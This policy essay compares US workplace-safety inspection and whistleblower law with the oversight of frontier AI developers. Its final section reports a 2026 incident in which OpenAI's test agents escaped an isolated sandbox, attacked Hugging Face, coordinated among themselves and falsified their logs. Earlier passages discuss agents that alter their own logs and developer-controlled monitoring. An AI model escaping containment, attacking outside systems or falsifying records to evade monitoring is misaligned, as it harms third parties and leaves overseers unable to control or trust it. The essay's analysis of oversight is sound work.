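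These are good studies, and they make it hard to argue that inspections are useless, but their results do not extend to every workplace. If 2.4 injuries are 9 percent of the total, a workplace in the 2023 study would otherwise have had about 27 serious injuries in five years. Few workplaces are that dangerous, and an inspection cannot prevent 2.4 injuries at an office that would have had none. The estimate about better targeting is calculated from past data, and OSHA might do less well choosing workplaces in advance. The online appendix by Johnson and colleagues has sections on workplaces that dropped out of the data, on whether the reported injury rates are valid, and on whether the results apply to workplaces outside the random sample.

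For AI, the size of the effect matters more than these details. Cutting injuries by 9 percent is well worth the cost of a visit, but a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe would need to do much better. The studies could measure this effect because injuries are common enough to count. Nobody could repeat them with five developers and a harm that may never have happened, so an AI regulator would have to judge its inspections by something else, such as the violations they uncover. The lack of data would also keep it from using the targeting that Johnson and colleagues propose, at least to choose between companies.

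### Ten inspectors for five developers

If a government hired ten inspectors to watch five frontier developers, it would have two inspectors per company. OSHA has about one for every 7,300 workplaces. By this measure, the AI regulator would be more than 14,000 times better staffed.

Counting visits leads to a similar conclusion. OSHA's 30,273 inspections in 2025 come to about 41 for each of the 736 inspectors it had in the middle of that year. At that pace, ten inspectors could do 410 inspections a year, or 82 at each of five developers. An AI developer would take much longer to inspect than a building site, but even if each inspection took fifty times as much work as OSHA's average, each developer would still get one or two a year. A developer could therefore be certain of a visit, whereas an ordinary employer under federal OSHA has about a 1 in 191 chance of one.

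The hopeful reading of OSHA's record is therefore right about companies, but less clearly right about what goes on inside them. An inspector following up a complaint about one machine looks only at that machine, and a plant may have hundreds. At a developer, the equivalent might be one agent, one training run or one set of permissions, and software can create these much faster than a factory can install machines.

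Agents do work that employees would otherwise do, so one could compare them with workers. The AFL-CIO counts one inspector for every 93,877 workers. A developer with two inspectors would have to run about 188,000 agents at once to match that ratio. That is a fairly large number of agents, but the AFL-CIO publishes its ratio as evidence that OSHA is badly understaffed.

Counting tasks gives a less reassuring result. If a company ran 1,000 agents that each finished ten tasks a day (both numbers are invented), they would complete 3.65 million tasks a year. With two inspectors per company, each examining 20 tasks a day for 220 days a year, the regulator would check 8,800 of those tasks, or 0.24 percent. That would be a smaller share than the roughly 0.52 percent of workplaces that federal OSHA inspects in a year.

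Whether this matters depends on how often the rule is broken. If one task in 1,000 breaks it, a random sample of 8,800 will contain about nine violations, and the inspectors are almost certain to find at least one. If only one task in a million breaks it, there will be three or four violations a year, and the chance that the sample includes any of them is below 1 percent. Random checks can therefore find frequent violations but will probably miss rare events, such as the catastrophes that the AI laws aim to prevent.

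Some violations also affect every task at once. If a company lets all its agents change the logs that record their actions, an inspector can discover this by checking the permissions once, however many agents there are. This is the AI version of the missing machine guard. An inspector can also check many of the duties in the state laws once for the whole company. One or two people could confirm that a company has published its framework and reviewed its risk assessments, but finding out whether its agents behave as the framework claims would take far more work.

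Nearly all the evidence at a developer is digital, so software could search every log for actions that the rules forbid, and inspectors would not have to read everything themselves. But someone has to describe those actions in advance, and the logs have to be complete. Sampling also depends on complete records, because inspectors can sample only the systems on the company's list. Better staffing would not help with an agent that the company had left off the list, unless an inspector came across it some other way.

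### Mines, where the law requires frequent visits

Mine inspection in the United States is the closest thing to a test of what OSHA could do with more inspectors. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), a separate agency in the Labor Department, must inspect every active underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice, whether or not anyone has complained.

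This takes a lot of people. MSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* lists 1,213 full-time equivalents for enforcement in fiscal 2026. The National Law Review reports almost 13,000 mines and roughly 300,000 miners, so MSHA has one enforcement employee for every 11 mines. Federal OSHA has one for about every 4,900 workplaces. Mines thus have more than 400 times as many enforcement staff per site, though far fewer than the two inspectors per company in the AI example.

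Even so, the National Law Review reports that an Inspector General's audit found nearly 1,600 mandatory MSHA inspections unfinished over fiscal years 2018 to 2021, although MSHA had reported a completion rate of nearly 100 percent. If all 13,000 mines were active and due at least two visits a year, MSHA had to make more than 100,000 inspections over the four years and missed at most about 1.5 percent of them. OSHA has never been in a position to attempt such complete coverage.

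MSHA changed its inspection requirements for mines that inspectors could not get into at first. As a result, according to Mining Connection, it left 176 mines uninspected for at least two years in a row. Gaps like these are worse than the same number of random omissions, because an operator with something to hide has a reason to make access difficult. If an AI regulator could not examine one of a company's systems, it would need to treat the inspection as unfinished, however many of the company's other systems it had examined.

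Staff cuts now threaten the required visits too. MSHA had 2,152 full-time equivalents in fiscal 2017 and 1,635 in fiscal 2026, a drop of 24 percent. The AFL-CIO, quoted in El Semanario (2026), says the agency no longer has enough inspectors to meet its legal duty. MSHA says it would meet the duty even on the smaller budget it has requested for 2027, with 1,590 staff. The House Appropriations Committee has approved a bill with a budget cut of that size, about 10 percent, according to Safety+Health's *House Appropriations Committee approves bill that would cut safety agency budgets*. MSHA's past reporting of its completion rate is a reason to have someone outside the agency check whether it completes the required visits.

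A legal minimum does seem to protect routine visits. OSHA's law sets no number of inspections, and OSHA planned 40 percent fewer for 2026 than it had carried out in 2024. MSHA cannot legally plan such a cut, and says it will concentrate its limited resources on what the statute requires. The AFL-CIO reports that MSHA has stopped "impact inspections", the extra visits it used to make to mines with a poor record of compliance or many injuries. If so, the minimum has protected routine visits to all mines, safe or dangerous, but not the extra visits to the worst ones. The work on targeting by Johnson and colleagues suggests that giving up targeted visits to keep routine ones is a mistake.

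It is hard to say how much safer the frequent visits make miners. Mining, quarrying, and oil and gas extraction together had 13.8 deaths per 100,000 workers in 2024, compared with 3.3 for all jobs. The higher rate does not show that inspection fails, since the work is inherently dangerous and MSHA does not inspect oil and gas wells. A study like the one in California would need a group of similar mines that were not inspected, but the law does not allow mines to go uninspected. A regulator that visited all five AI developers would have the same difficulty showing that its visits helped.

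### Who would do the inspecting

Very little in the American AI laws would force a state to hire inspectors. As Kwon and Casper read the laws, neither California nor New York requires anything like the four inspections a year that an underground mine must receive. The officials who receive the companies' reports can fulfill their duties without visiting the companies. An agency that misses an inspection under the Mine Act has failed in its duty, but under the federal framework that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed, a developer could release its model if the government missed a deadline.

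A small inspectorate would also be fragile, even if it had many inspectors per company. OSHA lost 13 percent of its inspectors in 16 months and kept operating, though it made fewer visits. In an office of ten, two resignations would remove a larger share of the staff and might leave no one who understood a particular kind of system. Developers could easily cause these resignations by offering the inspectors jobs.

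Even an agency in a state that wants strong regulation can be short of staff, as Cal/OSHA has been for some time. Panelists at the conference that Seyfarth Shaw describes said the shortage had caused Cal/OSHA to miss its citation benchmark in a federal audit. The audit also found that the agency had kept poor records of whether employers had corrected the hazards it identified.

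## Complaints from employees as the trigger for inspection

OSHA relies heavily on employees to tell it where to inspect. In fiscal 2025, 54 percent of its inspections were unprogrammed. Complaints led to 6,664 inspections, or 22 percent of the total, and referrals led to another 6,079, according to OSHA's enforcement figures.

This reliance will grow if OSHA cuts programmed inspections in 2027 as planned. OSHA estimates that it would still make between 15,400 and 17,600 unprogrammed inspections that year, about as many as the 16,311 it made in 2025. The conditions on OSHA's funding already bar most enforcement at firms with ten or fewer employees in industries with below-average injury rates. A complaint is one of the few things that can trigger a safety inspection at these firms.

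### How a complaint becomes a visit

The Act lets a current employee or an employee representative request an inspection in writing. A signed request that describes the hazard in reasonable detail is a formal complaint. OSHA must then inspect if it finds reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent danger or a violation that threatens physical harm. If it finds no such grounds, it must tell the complainant in writing. A phone call or an unsigned tip is an informal complaint and does not create these duties.

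Federal OSHA inspected after 40 percent of formal complaints, which are signed, and 20 percent of informal ones, according to AFL-CIO figures for 2023 in the American Society of Safety Professionals' *10 Facts About the State of Workplace Safety in the U.S* (2024). The signature may not explain the whole difference, because people are probably more willing to sign when the hazard is serious.

Most complaints lead only to an inquiry by phone and fax. In fiscal 2025, OSHA responded to 30,887 complaints and carried out 24,162 of these inquiries and 6,664 complaint inspections, so roughly one complaint in five led to a visit. OSHA responded quickly, beginning an inquiry within one working day or an inspection within five in 99 percent of cases.

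In an inquiry, the employer investigates itself. OSHA treats most reports of severe injuries, such as amputations and hospitalizations, in a similar way. In 2025, it handled 9,334 of these reports through "rapid response investigations", which rely on the employer's own findings, and inspected the workplace in only 3,444 cases, or about 27 percent. OSHA also plans to let employers answer certain complaints and referrals before it inspects the site.

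*OSHA Needs to Better Address Complaints and Referrals for Increased Worker Safety* (2023), an audit by an accounting firm for the Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General, examined a sample of 100 complaints and referrals from OSHA's Chicago, Dallas and Kansas City regions that were closed in fiscal 2019 or 2020. OSHA had interviewed the complainant in only 38 of the 76 cases that began with a complaint. In 11 of the 30 cases without a visit, the file contained no clear reason for not inspecting. OSHA could not find three of the files.

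The auditors suspected that OSHA lost evidence because of the missing interviews. Of 65 inspections with interviews, 41 led to a citation or penalty, while none of the five without interviews did. Five cases are too few to prove much, and OSHA said that some of those sites had closed or that interviews had taken place but were not in the file. OSHA generally disagreed with the recommendations and said its inspectors could judge when an interview was useful. California's inspectors, by contrast, must interview a representative number of employees and supervisors.

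Employees can speak with the inspector in private interviews and have a representative join the walk-around. According to OSHA's *Our Condolences*, a page about inspections after a death, the representative also attends the closing conference, where the inspector discusses likely violations and deadlines for correcting them. A workplace without a union may not have a representative.

OSHA promises to keep a complainant's identity confidential, but the inspection can still reveal who complained. It usually covers only the hazard in the complaint, so the employer can work out what was reported and who could have known about it. The planned shift toward unprogrammed inspections, which respond to events such as complaints and accidents, would make this worse. An employer cannot be sure that anyone complained when half of all visits are routine, but if three-quarters are unprogrammed, an employer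 that has had no accident has good reason to suspect a complaint.

### Who stays silent

A complaint requires both a hazard and a person willing to report it, so the number of complaints from a workplace is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. We cannot separate the two causes using OSHA's totals. The randomized studies of inspections tested visits that OSHA and Cal/OSHA had planned, so we cannot infer from the 9 percent fall in injuries what a visit after a complaint achieves.

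In the Inspector General's sample, OSHA issued a citation or penalty in 41 of the 70 inspections, or 59 percent. This is limited evidence that the complaints and referrals it acted on often pointed to real problems. But OSHA had already judged these cases worth a visit, and they provide no evidence about more dangerous workplaces where everyone kept quiet.

There is reason to think such workplaces exist. ASSP cites research that the government's main survey misses between one-third and two-thirds of work injuries, partly because some workers fear retaliation or would lose a bonus by reporting one. A worker who is afraid to report their own injury is unlikely to ask for an inspection. Latino workers die on the job at a rate 24 percent above the average, and Black workers at a rate 14 percent above it, so failing to report hazards in their jobs would be especially dangerous. Immigrants may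 have more to lose than others by complaining. The Labor Department's guide *Whistleblower protections* says the law forbids retaliation, including threats to call the immigration authorities, regardless of a worker's immigration status, but that this status may limit the remedies available.

Complaints can also rise when OSHA is less able to respond. According to Safety+Health's *DOL OIG report on OSHA*, the agency received 23,447 complaints between February and late October 2020, early in the pandemic. That was 15 percent more than in the same period of 2019, while inspections fell by half.

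An AI regulator, by contrast, could visit all five developers without waiting for complaints, so it would need them mainly to find the right system, training run or set of permissions inside each company. It would then be most harmful for employees to stay silent in a small team whose work nobody else could see.

### Retaliation and section 11(c)

Section 11(c) of the Act forbids employers to fire or otherwise punish workers for raising safety concerns, but the protection is weak. A worker has 30 days to file a retaliation complaint, while several other federal laws allow 180, according to ASSP. The worker cannot get the job back while the case is pending and cannot sue the employer under the Act.

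*Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, by Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that represents employers, describes how OSHA handles a whistleblower complaint. An investigator first checks whether the complaint meets the legal requirements, then asks the employer for its side and lets the worker reply. The investigator may also interview witnesses, collect documents and, in some cases, try to settle the dispute. If the evidence does not support the claim, OSHA dismisses it, and the worker can ask OSHA's whistleblower directorate for a review. If the evidence supports the claim, the case goes to the Labor Department's lawyers, who decide whether to sue, so a worker with a good case can still end up with nothing if they decline it.

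The Department of Labor sometimes sues employers for retaliating against workers. In April 2026, it announced a lawsuit against a South Dakota construction company that it accuses of firing a worker for reporting an injury (Department of Labor, 2026). Some of the other laws it enforces offer a quicker remedy. In January, the department itself ordered a Texas trucking company to reinstate and compensate a driver who had raised safety concerns (Department of Labor, 2026). It could do this without going to court because truck drivers have their own whistleblower statute.

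OSHA docketed 3,352 retaliation complaints in 2025 under all the laws it enforces, 11 percent more than the yearly average for 2018 to 2023, according to Conn Maciel Carey. About 70 percent of such complaints usually come under section 11(c), which would be about 2,350 in 2025. These figures count claims of retaliation, whether or not the worker won. OSHA's whistleblower staff has shrunk from 141 full-time equivalents in fiscal 2025 to 114 in 2026. If complaints continue at the 2025 rate, each employee will have about 29 new ones a year.

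The Trump administration's 2027 budget request proposes splitting this work. OSHA would keep the section 11(c) cases and 76 of the 114 staff. The other 38 would move to a new Office of Civil Rights in the Labor Department, which would handle the 24 other whistleblower laws, covering areas such as airlines, nuclear plants, food safety and securities. The White House describes the new office as taking on "most whistleblower functions". It would take on most of the laws, but together they account for only about 30 percent of complaints.

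The staff would be divided in roughly the same proportion as the work, so the plan would not necessarily slow investigations. But the new office would have other duties, such as handling discrimination complaints from the department's own employees. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's DOL Civil Rights Office Plan Sparks Efficiency Concerns* (2026) reports that the office would have a budget of $35 million and 110 employees for all its duties, and says the plan could create practical problems for employers and for workers seeking remedies. Conn Maciel Carey points out that nobody has explained who would investigate a complaint that falls under both section 11(c) and another law.

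### An engineer with something to report

An engineer at a frontier developer might find that an AI agent can change the logs of its own actions. Several conditions must be met for the engineer to be as useful to a regulator as a worker who reports a missing machine guard.

The engineer must first be able to see the problem. This is the easiest part of the test to pass, because someone at the company set the agent's permissions and others maintain the logs. But the company may let only a few people look up the permissions, so an engineer on another team might use the agent every day without knowing what they are.

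Recognizing the problem as a breach is harder. A worker can tell that an unguarded blade is dangerous without knowing the safety standard, but the engineer would have to know what the company had promised. SB 53 helps by requiring a published safety framework that employees can compare with what the company does. The company chooses the framework's wording, however. If it promises that agents can never alter their own logs, the breach is obvious, but if it promises only "appropriate monitoring", the engineer has a worry and no clear violation.

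The engineer is also less exposed to the harm than a machine operator, who may be saving their own hand by complaining. If the agent's altered logs hide an attack on another company, the victims are strangers, and the engineer may lose money by speaking up, since bad news or a delayed product can reduce the value of the company's shares. Some AI researchers think a catastrophe could harm everyone, themselves included, which gives them a personal reason to complain, but many of their colleagues may not share that belief.

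SB 53 protects disclosures to California's Attorney General, to certain federal officials and to certain coworkers. But OSHA must inspect if a formal complaint gives it reasonable grounds, and the engineer's report would not trigger any comparable duty. The Attorney General might investigate, or might file the report and wait for more. California has so far concentrated on protecting complainants, while OSHA's system both protects them and requires the agency to act on well-founded complaints.

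### Who has protection, and for what

Section 11(c) would not help the engineer, because it protects complaints about workers' safety and the danger here is to other people. SB 53 might, but Gantt, a law student who compared it with a proposed federal law, explains that it covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A member of the safety team presumably fits this description, but an engineer who maintains logging software may not, despite being well placed to spot the problem.

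SB 53 also covers a narrow range of subjects. An employee can report a breach of SB 53 itself, or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". That term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also occur in certain ways, such as through help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. An operator complaining to OSHA only has to describe a machine that could injure one person.

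Critics say California made too many concessions in its AI whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. *California's hi-tech whistleblower law falling short* (Khalid, 2026) notes that some AI companies lobbied against the bill and that internet freedom advocates consider the result too watered down to protect whistleblowers effectively.

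The criticism is fair for dangers that break no law, but weaker for violations. Gantt notes that older whistleblower protections generally cover employees who report violations of law, so they might protect an engineer outside the safety team who reported a clear breach of SB 53. But the engineer would have to know in advance whether the danger broke the law. Gantt thinks this uncertainty alone may keep many people quiet.

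The proposed federal law would protect far more people. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on May 15, 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. It was still a bill in July 2026, when *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* by Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) supported it and proposed changes. The table compares SB 53, as Gantt describes it, with the text of the Senate bill.

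| | California SB 53 | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 1, 2026 | Introduced in May 2025; not enacted by July 2026 |
| Employers | Frontier developers; some provisions apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Almost any employer |
| People protected | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
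| What they can report | Breaches of SB 53; specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk | Breaches of federal law involving AI; failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced model |
| To whom | Attorney General, certain federal officials, certain coworkers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors, and colleagues with authority to act |
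| Contracts | Cannot prohibit protected reports | Cannot waive the bill's rights or require arbitration first |

The bill would also correct the main defects of section 11(c). An employee who suffered retaliation would first file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary had not issued a final decision within 180 days, and the employee had not caused the delay in bad faith, the employee could sue in federal court and have a jury decide the case. An employee who won would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and legal costs.

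These complaints would go to the Department of Labor, which wants to split up its whistleblower program. The bill names the Secretary of Labor rather than OSHA, so the Secretary could choose who investigates. If the 2027 plan goes ahead, AI cases would probably go to the new Office of Civil Rights, along with cases under the other laws that OSHA gives up. Its investigators would have little reason to know how an AI agent works, but they would mostly need to judge why a company punished an employee, which investigators already do for airlines and banks. Employees could also go to court, so a slow office could delay a case but not block it permanently.

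One part of the bill protects people who report violations of federal law, but the American laws on internal AI use are state laws. Gitau and colleagues warn that this part would therefore not protect a researcher who reports a breach of California's safety framework rules. The researcher could instead rely on the part about substantial dangers, but would then have to show both the danger and the company's failure to respond appropriately. Gitau and colleagues want to delete the second requirement because a company could cite almost any response, however superficial, as a defense.

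They also found that the bill's definition of who is covered leaves some people out. Staff of outside organizations that test a developer's models often have no employment or contract with the developer, so the bill might not protect them, even though they could see the developer misreport a test result. Independent auditors could also give a regulator information, but they too need some protection from the developer, which can end their access.

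In November 2026, a panel of four experts that Governor Gavin Newsom convened recommended extending California's AI whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees, CalMatters reported. This would bring SB 53's coverage closer to that of the federal bill, but it would not change the high threshold for catastrophic risk or necessarily protect employees outside safety work. Legislators can introduce new bills when they return on December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised quick action on incident reporting and the power to shut systems down, but his statement, as quoted by CalMatters, does not mention whistleblowers.

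Covering former employees would fix a weakness that OSHA also has. OSHA defines a complaint as a notice from a current employee or a representative of employees. Workers who have quit have less to fear from their former employer, and at an AI company they may be the most willing to talk.

### Why AI staff might speak, or keep quiet

AI researchers are in a much stronger position than most people who complain to OSHA. They are scarce and well paid, and competitors want to hire them, so losing a job would hurt them less than it would hurt a roofer. Some have already criticized their employers in public. Gantt describes an open letter of June 2024 in which nine current and former OpenAI employees accused the company of "recklessly racing" toward artificial general intelligence. He also cites an anonymous survey from the same year in which many employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic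 said they were worried about their employers' approach.

Unlike an OSHA complaint, an open letter expresses a general concern, and an inspector needs to know which system to look at and what is wrong with it. The more specific a report is, the more likely it is to contain confidential information and to identify its author. The willingness of AI developers' staff to sign letters is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that they will report a problem with a particular agent's permissions.

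Financial pressure discourages employees from reporting. OpenAI initially made former researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's equity, worth about $1.7 million, conditional on his agreeing not to disparage the company. He spoke out anyway, but others in the same position may have stayed silent without anyone knowing.

The federal bill's remedy does not fit this kind of pay well. Suppose a researcher earns $500,000 a year (an invented figure), loses the job for reporting a danger, and finds an equally good one two months later. The lost salary is about $83,000, and the award would be double that, $167,000, or a tenth of what Kokotajlo had at stake. The sooner the researcher finds another job, the smaller the award. Gitau and colleagues note that the law on unvested equity is unsettled and want the bill to include equity explicitly.

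Confidentiality agreements can deter people from reporting even when a court would not enforce them. Under both SB 53 and the federal bill, a contract could not take away an employee's right to make a protected report. An employee who has signed a strict agreement may not know this, and asking the company's lawyers would reveal the plan to report. Gitau and colleagues would therefore forbid employers from impeding or discouraging protected reports, as a securities rule already does. They would also protect employees on work visas, since the federal bill does not address retaliation through immigration status.

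No contract rule can stop complainants on small teams from being easy to identify. OSHA can hide which of 200 people working near a machine complained, but an inspector who asked about a training run known to only three people would nearly identify the source. An AI regulator would have an advantage here because it would oversee few companies. An inspector who visited every developer each quarter could hold a tip until the next routine visit and ask about the training run along with twenty other things. OSHA can rarely do this because most of the employers it covers have no routine visit scheduled. An urgent danger could not wait that long, so the employees with the most serious reports would still be the most exposed.

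### When agents do the work

A complaint system needs human witnesses, and a developer that hands its research to AI agents has fewer of them. When a team of engineers writes the code for a training run, any of them can notice a problem and report it. But if an agent writes the code, launches the run and reads the results, perhaps one person checks the outcome, and the steps in between are recorded only in logs that might go unread.

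In the earlier example, 1,000 agents each complete ten tasks a day. If 50 employees supervised those agents, each employee would be responsible for 200 tasks a day, and spending two minutes on each task would take almost seven hours. In practice, the employees would look at a sample, or at whatever the software flagged, so they could miss a rare breach for the same reason that the regulator's inspectors would.

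Some breaches would still come to light because the victims could notice them, as when AI agents attacked governments, banks and private companies in 2026. But an agent that weakens the next model's safety training has no outside victim at first, and the employees who could have seen it may be working on something else.

A developer could have AI agents watch each other and flag suspicious actions. No employee would have to take a personal risk, so fear of dismissal would not distort the flags. Software could also check far more tasks than people can. But the flags would go to the developer, which also decides what the monitoring agents look for and can change their instructions. A flag could replace an employee's complaint only if it reached someone outside the company, or at least stayed in a record that the developer could not edit. Even then, the regulator would be relying on the company's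 own equipment.

The California panel addressed part of this problem by recommending that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. A regulator could use that figure to see where human witnesses were becoming scarce and send inspectors there. The definition of a protected employee also matters more when there are fewer witnesses. If only three people can see what a group of agents is doing, and one is a contractor, SB 53 currently leaves at least one of the three unprotected.

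## A general duty to prevent recognized hazards

An employee's report leads to a citation only if the law forbids what the employee describes. No OSHA standard covers how a company confines an AI agent, and an engineer who finds that an agent can change its own logs may have only a vaguely worded company framework to judge the problem against. OSHA uses the general duty clause to fill similar gaps in its standards for physical hazards.

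The clause requires each employer to provide a workplace "free from recognized hazards" that cause or are likely to cause "death or serious physical harm" to its employees. OSHA can use it in place of a specific standard for a very long time. ISHN's *New regulatory agenda updates OSHA standards action* notes that OSHA still relies on it to protect workers from heat. The agency plans to finalize a heat standard in October 2027, according to J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda* (2026), nearly 57 years after Congress passed the Act.

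### What OSHA has to prove

To cite an employer under a standard, OSHA mostly has to show that the employer broke the rule. Under the general duty clause, it has to prove four things:

1. A condition or activity in the workplace presented a hazard.
2. The employer or its industry recognized the hazard.
3. The hazard was likely to cause death or serious physical harm.
4. A feasible means existed to eliminate or materially reduce it.

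OSHA can cite an employer for a hazard before it has hurt anyone. The word "likely" in the third element describes the consequences of an accident, so OSHA has to show that an accident would probably cause serious harm, but not that an accident was probable.

The fourth element is often the hardest to prove. In *National Realty* (1973), a foreman rode on the outside of a front-end loader, despite a company rule against it, and died when it toppled over. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. accepted that riding on the equipment was a recognized hazard. But it threw out the citation because the Labor Department had not specified what more the company should have done, such as better training or stricter discipline, or shown that it would have worked.

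The court also said that an employer need not plan for conduct so strange that conscientious experts in the industry would not have considered it. But a precaution can be feasible even if companies in the industry do not normally use it, as long as safety experts know it works.

An AI agent that ignores its instructions poses much the same problem as the foreman. The developer can point to the instruction, and the regulator has to say what would have made the agent comply, or what would have prevented the harm when it didn't.

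OSHA did better in *SeaWorld v. Perez* (2014), which began when a killer whale killed a trainer at SeaWorld's park in Florida. The agency cited SeaWorld for exposing trainers to close contact with the whales during shows. The same appeals court upheld the citation, so SeaWorld had to keep trainers behind a barrier or at a minimum distance from the whales, as OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause* (2025) recounts. SeaWorld had argued that its training and safety procedures already controlled the danger, but the majority treated those procedures as evidence that the company recognized the danger. SeaWorld had also restricted contact with the whales after the death, which made it hard to claim that separation was impossible.

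Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, dissented. He argued that the clause does not let OSHA regulate the normal activities of sports and entertainment, however dangerous. He thought the majority's reasoning would let the Labor Department ban punt returns in football or speeding in motor racing, and that Congress would not have granted such a power without saying so.

OSHA lost *A.H. Sturgill Roofing* (2019), a heat case in which a temporary worker collapsed on his first day on a roof and later died. The Review Commission found that OSHA had not proved that conditions that day amounted to excessive heat, or that its proposed precautions would have made a material difference.

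Heat becomes dangerous gradually and affects some people sooner than others, unlike a killer whale, which is obviously dangerous. An AI model's skill at hacking also grows gradually, so an AI regulator could lose cases for the same reason as in *Sturgill* unless a statute or standard specified where the danger begins.

### The proposed exemption for inherently risky work

In July 2025, OSHA proposed to adopt Kavanaugh's view as a rule. The clause would no longer cover a hazard if the risky activity was integral to the essential function of "a professional or performance-based occupation" and the hazard could not be eliminated without fundamentally altering the activity.

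OSHA's main reason is a line of recent Supreme Court decisions. In 2022, the Court blocked OSHA's pandemic rule requiring large employers to have their workers vaccinated or tested, because the agency had claimed power over a question of vast economic and political significance without clear authority from Congress. OSHA now thinks that courts might, for the same reason, block it from regulating professional sports or stunt work under the phrase "recognized hazards."

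OSHA estimates that the exemption would affect about 1,500 employees at 514 employers. The number of employers depends on a guess that each employer has three affected employees. If each had only one, the exemption would affect 1,541 employers.

Opponents worry that the proposal would reach far beyond the sectors it lists, such as live entertainment, animal handling and professional sports. The Regulatory Review's *Proposed OSHA Rule Is Dangerous for Workers and the Law* points out that the proposal calls this list "non-exhaustive", so the Labor Department could add others. *OSHA's Aggressive Deregulatory Efforts Begin* (2025), by Morgan Lewis, a law firm that represents employers, likewise says OSHA's reasoning could apply to any occupation with inherent risks. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that focuses on low- and middle-income workers, asked OSHA to withdraw the proposal.

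Several state agencies also objected, according to Bloomberg Government's *OSHA Plan Saps Enforcement Power for Dangerous Jobs, States Warn* (2025). Kentucky, which limits its program's power to go beyond federal standards, said the change would leave its horse-racing and bourbon industries partly unregulated. Puerto Rico's agency was concerned about heat and violence in construction and emergency response, where employers could call both risks inherent in the job.

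Lawyers for employers see the proposal as narrower than its critics do. JD Supra's *OSHA’s Proposed General Duty Clause Modifications* argues that critics have misunderstood it, since OSHA would still expect employers to make reasonable efforts to reduce a risk without changing the nature of the work. Panelists at the conference Seyfarth Shaw describes also thought it would clarify the duty without removing it. One management lawyer told Bloomberg Government that the clause sometimes unreasonably burdens employers for hazards inherent in a job.

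The critics have the stronger argument. OSHA's estimate of 514 employers reflects how it intends to use the exemption now, but the two conditions would bind it for longer, and neither mentions entertainment. Nurses and research engineers also work in professional occupations. The proposal was not yet final in July 2026, when J. J. Keller reported that OSHA would hold public hearings on it and other proposals starting August 19.

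A law for AI developers would have to settle the same issue. A company that tests how well its models can hack could argue that removing the danger would make the test useless. In *SeaWorld*, the court let the whale show continue and required only a barrier. An AI law could similarly let the company test dangerous abilities but require it to keep the models from reaching anyone outside.

### Why the clause cannot cover AI harms to the public

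OSHA could not use the existing clause for this purpose, because it protects only the employer's own employees. If an agent under test at an AI company disabled a hospital's computers and a patient died, the clause would not apply, since neither the patient nor the hospital's doctors work for the AI company.

An AI version would therefore need a new statute. OSHA is unlikely to be able to cover AI by interpreting the existing Act broadly. In the 2022 decision, the Supreme Court held that the Act lets OSHA regulate workplace safety but not public health in general. Protecting hospitals and banks from AI agents is even further from workplace safety than vaccinating office workers.

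California came close to enacting such a duty. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, includes a legislative finding that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. But the finding does not bind companies. The binding sections require them, among other things, to publish a framework and follow it, but none requires the result to be reasonably safe.

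### Agents under test break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To get an accurate result, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, and it ran the test in an environment isolated from the internet. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, apparently because they had reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but had not told them to attack another company.

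The attack lasted about two and a half days. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and about 700 joined the attack. It also reports that the agents falsified parts of their activity logs. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down itself. According to the state's later lawsuit, OpenAI says it learned of its agents' role only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

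Much of what the public knows comes from a report by METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organizations that OpenAI allowed to investigate. Their access was limited to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but much weaker evidence of what the company knew beforehand.

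Other incidents came to light during the summer and fall. Anthropic and Meta found that their models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and Reuters tied OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website. In its lawsuit, California also alleges attacks on foreign government databases holding health information, and an attack in which OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

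### Why SB 53 did not require a report

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. AGORA's copy defines four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
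- A model deceives its developer in order to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens during an evaluation designed to elicit the deception.

At a hearing on August 10, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The first three categories clearly did not apply, because nobody is known to have died or been injured and the damage was far below the law's $1 billion threshold.

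The fourth category is harder to dismiss. The law excludes evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so KQED is wrong to say that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. If the agents falsified their logs to hide from OpenAI's monitoring, the remaining question is whether this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The state answered about two weeks before the outside investigators published their findings on the agents' behavior, so it may have decided without the most relevant evidence.

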